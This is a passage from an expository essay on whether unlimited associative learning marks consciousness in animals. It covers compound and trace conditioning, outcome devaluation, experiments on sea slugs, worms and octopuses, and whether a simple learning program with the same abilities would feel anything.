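|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
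| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training methods can find these values from the network's errors. The trained network responds to the combination itself, using three units that add and compare numbers. Unless Berg is right that learning is itself feeling, there is little reason to think that the network feels anything. Compound learning alone is therefore a poor sign of consciousness, even when adding the responses to the parts cannot explain the response to the combination.

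Defenders of UAL can agree, because they rely on the full combination of abilities. But few studies have directly tested that combination. Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, points out that honeybees can learn about novel compound images and do second-order conditioning with smells, but that nobody had tested whether they could do second-order conditioning with novel compounds.

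In people, the theory predicts that unlimited associative learning (UAL) is impossible with an image that a mask keeps out of awareness. Birch describes an experiment in which people learned to expect a shock after masked pictures, including pictures of wallabies, which count as compound and fairly novel stimuli. That counts against a claim by Bronfman and colleagues that masked pictures support conditioning only if they show something like an angry face. It doesn't refute the theory, because the learning was first-order. Birch knew of no experiment that had found second-order conditioning with masked stimuli, and of none that had looked for it and failed to find it.

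### Is the sea slug really limited?

Bronfman and colleagues exclude *Aplysia* on the grounds that it can only change the strength of existing associations between stimuli that already trigger reflexes. The best-known experiments fit this description, because touching the siphon made slugs withdraw even before training. Operant learning doesn't obviously undermine the exclusion either, because biting is innate and nobody rewarded the slugs for combining movements in a new way.

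Other results fit less well, because the slug did more than repeat an old response more strongly. Pairing a smell with shock made the smell suppress feeding as well as strengthen defence, and pairing a touch with shock could change the shape of the siphon's response. Weak connections for these new responses may already have existed, but that is probably also true of a rabbit that learns to blink at a tone, and these writers attribute UAL to all vertebrates they know have been tested. Anyone who excludes the slug because of earlier connections needs to explain why the rabbit should not be excluded too.

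The slug also seems to meet the third condition, because its gill-withdrawal reflex shows second-order conditioning. The stimuli were simple, so this is not second-order learning about novel compounds. But Bronfman and colleagues say that the land snails *Helix* and *Limax* might have UAL, partly because they show blocking and second-order conditioning. There is some evidence of both in *Aplysia* too, although the snails also have a specialised brain region for smell, which strengthens their case.

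By 2020 the proponents had become more careful. Birch and colleagues call the absence of UAL in gastropods, the class that includes *Aplysia* and the snails, "very tentative". They cite second-order taste learning in a pond snail, and say they know of no comparable tests of whether gastropods can discriminate among compounds. So the slug may seem to lack UAL mainly because this ability hasn't been tested. An experimenter could shock the tail after a touch to the siphon or a touch to the mantle shelf, but never after both together. If the slug came to withdraw less from the double touch than from either single one, adding together what it had learned about each touch could not explain the result.

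### Can a worm learn about a combination?

Bronfman and colleagues claim that nobody has shown the worm learning about a compound as a whole. They also claim that it can only link each element of a compound to the outcome separately. This second claim is much stronger, and it doesn't follow from the first.

Blocking experiments that Merritt and colleagues published three years later give some reason to doubt it. Worms that had starved with salt and benzaldehyde together fully showed what they had learned about benzaldehyde only on salty agar. If they had simply learned that benzaldehyde goes with hunger, they should have avoided it on plain agar too. Worms that had stored the combination of salt and benzaldehyde would behave this way.

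But there are simpler explanations. The salt may have been a context that aided recall, or each element may have had a learned strength too small to affect behavior alone, as in the example with two strengths of 0.6. To rule out the adding of strengths, an experimenter could starve worms with salt alone and with benzaldehyde alone, but feed them when both are present. Worms that then avoided each one separately but approached the two together would have solved a version of the exclusive-or problem.

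The novelty condition is also awkward for the worm, because most of the smells and tastes in these experiments attract or repel it before any training. However, training can reverse the worm's response rather than just strengthen an existing preference, as when worms that had avoided 1-nonanol came to approach it. The simplest test of second-order conditioning would be to train worms to associate a smell with acid, and then pair a new smell with the first one, without acid. Control worms would need to be exposed to the two smells at separate times, because exposure alone also changes how worms respond to a smell.

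### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning has a more direct link with awareness in people. In the standard experiment, a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye, and the volunteer learns to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone continues until the puff ends, whereas in trace conditioning it stops before the puff begins, so the brain has to retain something across the gap.

*Tasting light through hydrogen peroxide* (Bhatla, 2014) describes the best-known comparison, which Robert Clark and Larry Squire published in 1998. Volunteers watched a silent film while two sounds played, only one of which came before the air puff. Afterwards they answered 17 true-or-false questions about the order of events. With delay conditioning, people learned to blink whether or not they had worked out which sound predicted the puff. When there was a gap of half a second or a second between the sound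 and the puff, only those who had worked it out learned, on average.

Bhatla obtained the original data and looked at each person's results. Combining the groups gives these figures:

| Procedure | People who learned | Their average score out of 17 | People who did not learn | Their average score out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 11 | 11.6 | 11 | 12.2 |
| Trace | 8 | 14.8 | 18 | 11.8 |

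The pattern is clear, but it comes from only eight people. Other experiments have since found the same link, some using electric shock instead of the air puff. Bhatla also raises the possibility that awareness helps with any difficult task, and that a gap just makes the task harder.

Several researchers, including Peter Lovibond and David Shanks, dispute the contrast between trace and delay conditioning, arguing that delay conditioning also depends on awareness. If they are right, trace conditioning isn't special, but awareness would matter for more kinds of human learning.

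There is also evidence of trace conditioning without ordinary awareness. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, cites an experiment by Arzi and colleagues in which sleeping people learned to associate stimuli separated by a gap. This does not quite show learning without consciousness, because sleepers can have experiences, but the sleepers could hardly have been working out how the stimuli were related. Animals can also learn flavour aversions from illness under anaesthetic, which is an extreme case because the gap between the flavour and the illness can last hours.

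Another difficulty is that "awareness" in these experiments means knowing how the sounds and puffs were related. Every volunteer was awake and presumably heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but those who failed to learn lacked this knowledge. So even a perfect correlation would only connect trace conditioning with noticing a relationship. It would leave open whether an animal that feels discomfort but notices no such relationship could learn.

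Bhatla nevertheless hoped that trace conditioning might provide a test for consciousness in *C. elegans*. Two earlier experiments had come close to demonstrating trace conditioning in the worm. In one, researchers dipped worms in a solution of sodium or chloride for ten seconds and then in copper sulfate, which worms avoid. The worms later left a spot of the paired ion sooner. In the other, worms exposed to propanol and then, 30 seconds later, to acid became less attracted to propanol, but so did worms exposed to the acid first. Propanol cannot predict acid that has already come, and traces of either chemical might have stayed on the worm, leaving no real gap between the two.

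To avoid this problem, Bhatla looked for stimuli that an experimenter could switch on and off quickly. In the first tests, worms smelled isoamyl alcohol for five seconds, and a bright light shone on their heads during the last two. The light makes worms reverse, but none of the seven worms learned to reverse at the smell, perhaps because they soon stopped responding to the light. Carbon dioxide, which slows worms down, kept its effect over 30 trials, so Bhatla paired the smell with that instead and tracked many worms at once. After 20 pairings, the smell alone still made the worms speed up slightly, as it does in untrained worms. Tests with other spacings, octanol and changes in oxygen also produced no learning.

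We can infer little about consciousness from these failures, because the worms failed at delay conditioning as well as trace conditioning, and Clark and Squire's evidence suggests that people can manage delay conditioning without awareness. Bronfman and colleagues cite Bhatla's thesis as finding conditioning only when the two stimuli occurred together, but Bhatla's own experiments found none even then. Bhatla concludes that whether worms are conscious remains unresolved. Fruit flies did better in a 2022 experiment cited by Gottlieb, learning about a visual cue across gaps of up to 20 seconds.

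A simple mechanism may be enough to bridge a short gap between a signal and its outcome. Lingering calcium seems to do this in *Aplysia*'s touch neurons, and a program can do it with a number that halves every second after the signal. If trace conditioning requires awareness in people, the reason must be how people bridge the gap.

### Changing what a reward is worth

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine look for feeling in goal-directed behaviour, meaning actions an animal performs for the sake of their outcome. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, Dickinson and Balleine argue that such behaviour implies consciousness and requires two representations, one of the link between the action and its outcome and one of the outcome as a goal.

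Psychologists test for these with outcome devaluation:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, for instance by making the rat ill after eating it.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

A rat that presses less in the third step must be using what it knows about the food, because it has had no chance to learn that pressing now leads to something bad. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

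In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, illness reduced rats' lever pressing for a food only if the rats had tasted the food again before the test. Their explanation is that illness changes how the food will taste, but the rat's idea of the food keeps its old value until the rat samples it and finds it disgusting. In this account, feeling conveys the change in the body to the system that plans actions.

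This gives felt valence a more definite role than UAL does, and it would explain why simple reinforcement can do without it. But other mechanisms can fill that role too. The two-action program from earlier stores one value for ingesting, which is 0.66 after three rewards. If the programmer makes seaweed worthless, the program's probability of ingesting stays at 66 percent until it ingests again and gets no reward. Suppose a second program stores separately that ingesting leads to seaweed and that seaweed is worth 1, with rejecting worth 0. It ingests with a probability of 73 percent. If the stored worth of seaweed drops to 0, that probability falls to 50 percent without another attempt.

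The second program passes the devaluation test. A programmer could also make it update the value it assigns to seaweed only when it next tastes some, so that it would need a second taste, as Balleine and Dickinson's rats did. Passing the test is good evidence that an animal represents outcomes, and Balleine and Dickinson's theory predicts the need for a second taste, but neither result shows that the animal feels the updating signal.

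The main operant experiments on the worm and the slug had no devaluation step, so they do not show that either animal can pass a devaluation test. The slugs that received nerve stimulation after biting had no food to devalue. The worms in the T-shaped maze kept choosing the arm where food had been, which fits either habit or a memory of the food. Hunger changes how a worm responds to a smell, but that isn't enough to pass, because hunger can act directly on the circuit for that smell. A better experiment would let worms learn that one arm holds a particular strain of bacteria, infect them with that strain somewhere else, and then return them to the empty maze. Worms that avoided the arm on the first trial would come close to passing, provided the arm did not smell of the bacteria.

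### Which theories accept the marker?

Birch and colleagues present UAL as something that supporters of many theories could accept as a sign of consciousness. Gottlieb argues that few of them can. He concentrates on trace conditioning, because the proponents say that the same mechanisms underlie all the parts of UAL. On their account, an animal that learns across a gap must have made information about the cue available to many parts of its brain at once, which psychologists call global access. Gottlieb therefore asks which theories treat global access as evidence of consciousness:

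| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Gottlieb's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The brain makes it available to many systems | Accepts the marker |
| Jesse Prinz's theory of attention | Attention makes it available to working memory | Accepts the marker |
| Recurrent processing | Signals return from later sensory areas to earlier ones | Rejects it |
| Higher-order theories | The animal represents its own mental state | Mostly reject it |
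| Integrated information | The system's parts do more together than separately | Probably rejects it |
| Midbrain theory | The midbrain, or something like it, models the body in space | Rejects it |

Even if fruit flies need a global workspace to learn across 20 seconds, most higher-order theories would still imply that they are not conscious, because a fly probably has no concept of itself or of its own mental states. Birch and colleagues admit that their framework conflicts with these theories.

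Gottlieb's other verdicts depend on a strict idea of evidence. He says a fact is evidence for a conclusion only if it makes the conclusion probable and has an explanatory connection with it. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills almost certainly won't become pregnant, but his taking them is no evidence of that.

The man was just as unlikely to become pregnant without the pills, so taking them did not change the probability. The example therefore doesn't show that evidence has to explain anything. If evidence is whatever occurs more often when a conclusion is true than when it is false, UAL could count as evidence of consciousness even on a theory that gives global access no role in producing it, as long as UAL and consciousness occurred together often enough. Gottlieb grants that many theories might accept the marker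 in this weaker sense. His argument still shows that how much UAL raises the probability of consciousness depends heavily on the theory, so UAL cannot settle disputes between theories as its proponents hoped.

Other critics would draw the line elsewhere. Veit and the biologist Louis Irwin think UAL is too strict a criterion, because simple felt evaluation would be enough for consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that such evaluation would be useless without the other capacities that go with UAL. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks the criterion is too lenient, because UAL is evidence only of intelligent processing. He attributes feeling to some birds and mammals that do things like play imaginatively and understand what others feel.

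### Learning in separate parts of an octopus

Jablonka and Ginsburg credit octopuses, among other animals, with unlimited associative learning (UAL), but Key and Brown argue that octopus learning gives no evidence of pain. An octopus needs its inferior frontal system to learn by touch which of two textures brings a shock. Without that system, it can still learn from shocks about things it sees, a kind of learning that depends on two other lobes.

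Key and Brown say that if pain drove both kinds of learning, it would have to arise separately in each region. They find that implausible because the wiring in these regions resembles that of the human hippocampus, which helps people remember painful events but does not seem to produce the pain.

Pain might instead arise in one place and influence both. Key and Brown reject one candidate, a centre that controls the arms, because they find no pathway from there to the touch-learning region, but other sources remain possible. Telling two textures apart is also much simpler than UAL, so the surgery does not show that an octopus could learn about novel compounds, and build on what it had learned, without feeling anything. But it does suggest that impressive learning can come from several fairly independent circuits. An animal that passes each test for UAL separately may therefore lack the single,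 integrated system that the argument for consciousness requires.

### A program with the whole package

Each part of UAL has a simple artificial version. Hidden units can handle combinations of stimuli, temporal-difference learning produces second-order conditioning, a stored value that decays over time can bridge the gap between a stimulus and its outcome, and storing each outcome's value separately allows quick revaluation. A programmer could put all of these into one modest agent. If UAL showed that a system was conscious, this agent would be conscious, and the liberalism objection would apply again.

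Bronfman and colleagues reply that they regard UAL as sufficient for consciousness only in systems that evolved biologically. They compare it with heredity. A genetic algorithm, a program that copies and mutates strings of digits, has unlimited heredity, but this doesn't make the computer alive. In an animal, learning is part of a body with hormones, an immune system and needs of its own.

Birch and colleagues also distinguish original cases from derived ones. A virus has open-ended heredity without being fully alive, but it depends on living cells. In the same way, an artificial system could perform UAL without experience, but only because conscious people had built it. UAL would still mark the point at which consciousness had evolved.

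The comparison with a virus is not very close, because a virus needs a host each time it reproduces, whereas a finished program can go on learning without its designers. But the reply does work as a defense of using UAL as a marker of feeling in animals. Feathers are a reliable sign of warm blood in animals alive today, although nothing about a feather requires warm blood, and UAL might be a sign of feeling in the same way.

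But if a machine that feels nothing could have UAL, the learning itself does not require feeling. At most, evolution could not produce such learning without also producing feeling, and the proponents would need to explain why no animal could have evolved to learn the way the machine does. Their list of eight features is meant to explain this, but it shows only that animals with UAL need certain kinds of processing. It leaves open whether that processing has to be felt, which is the same question that simple reinforcement raised.
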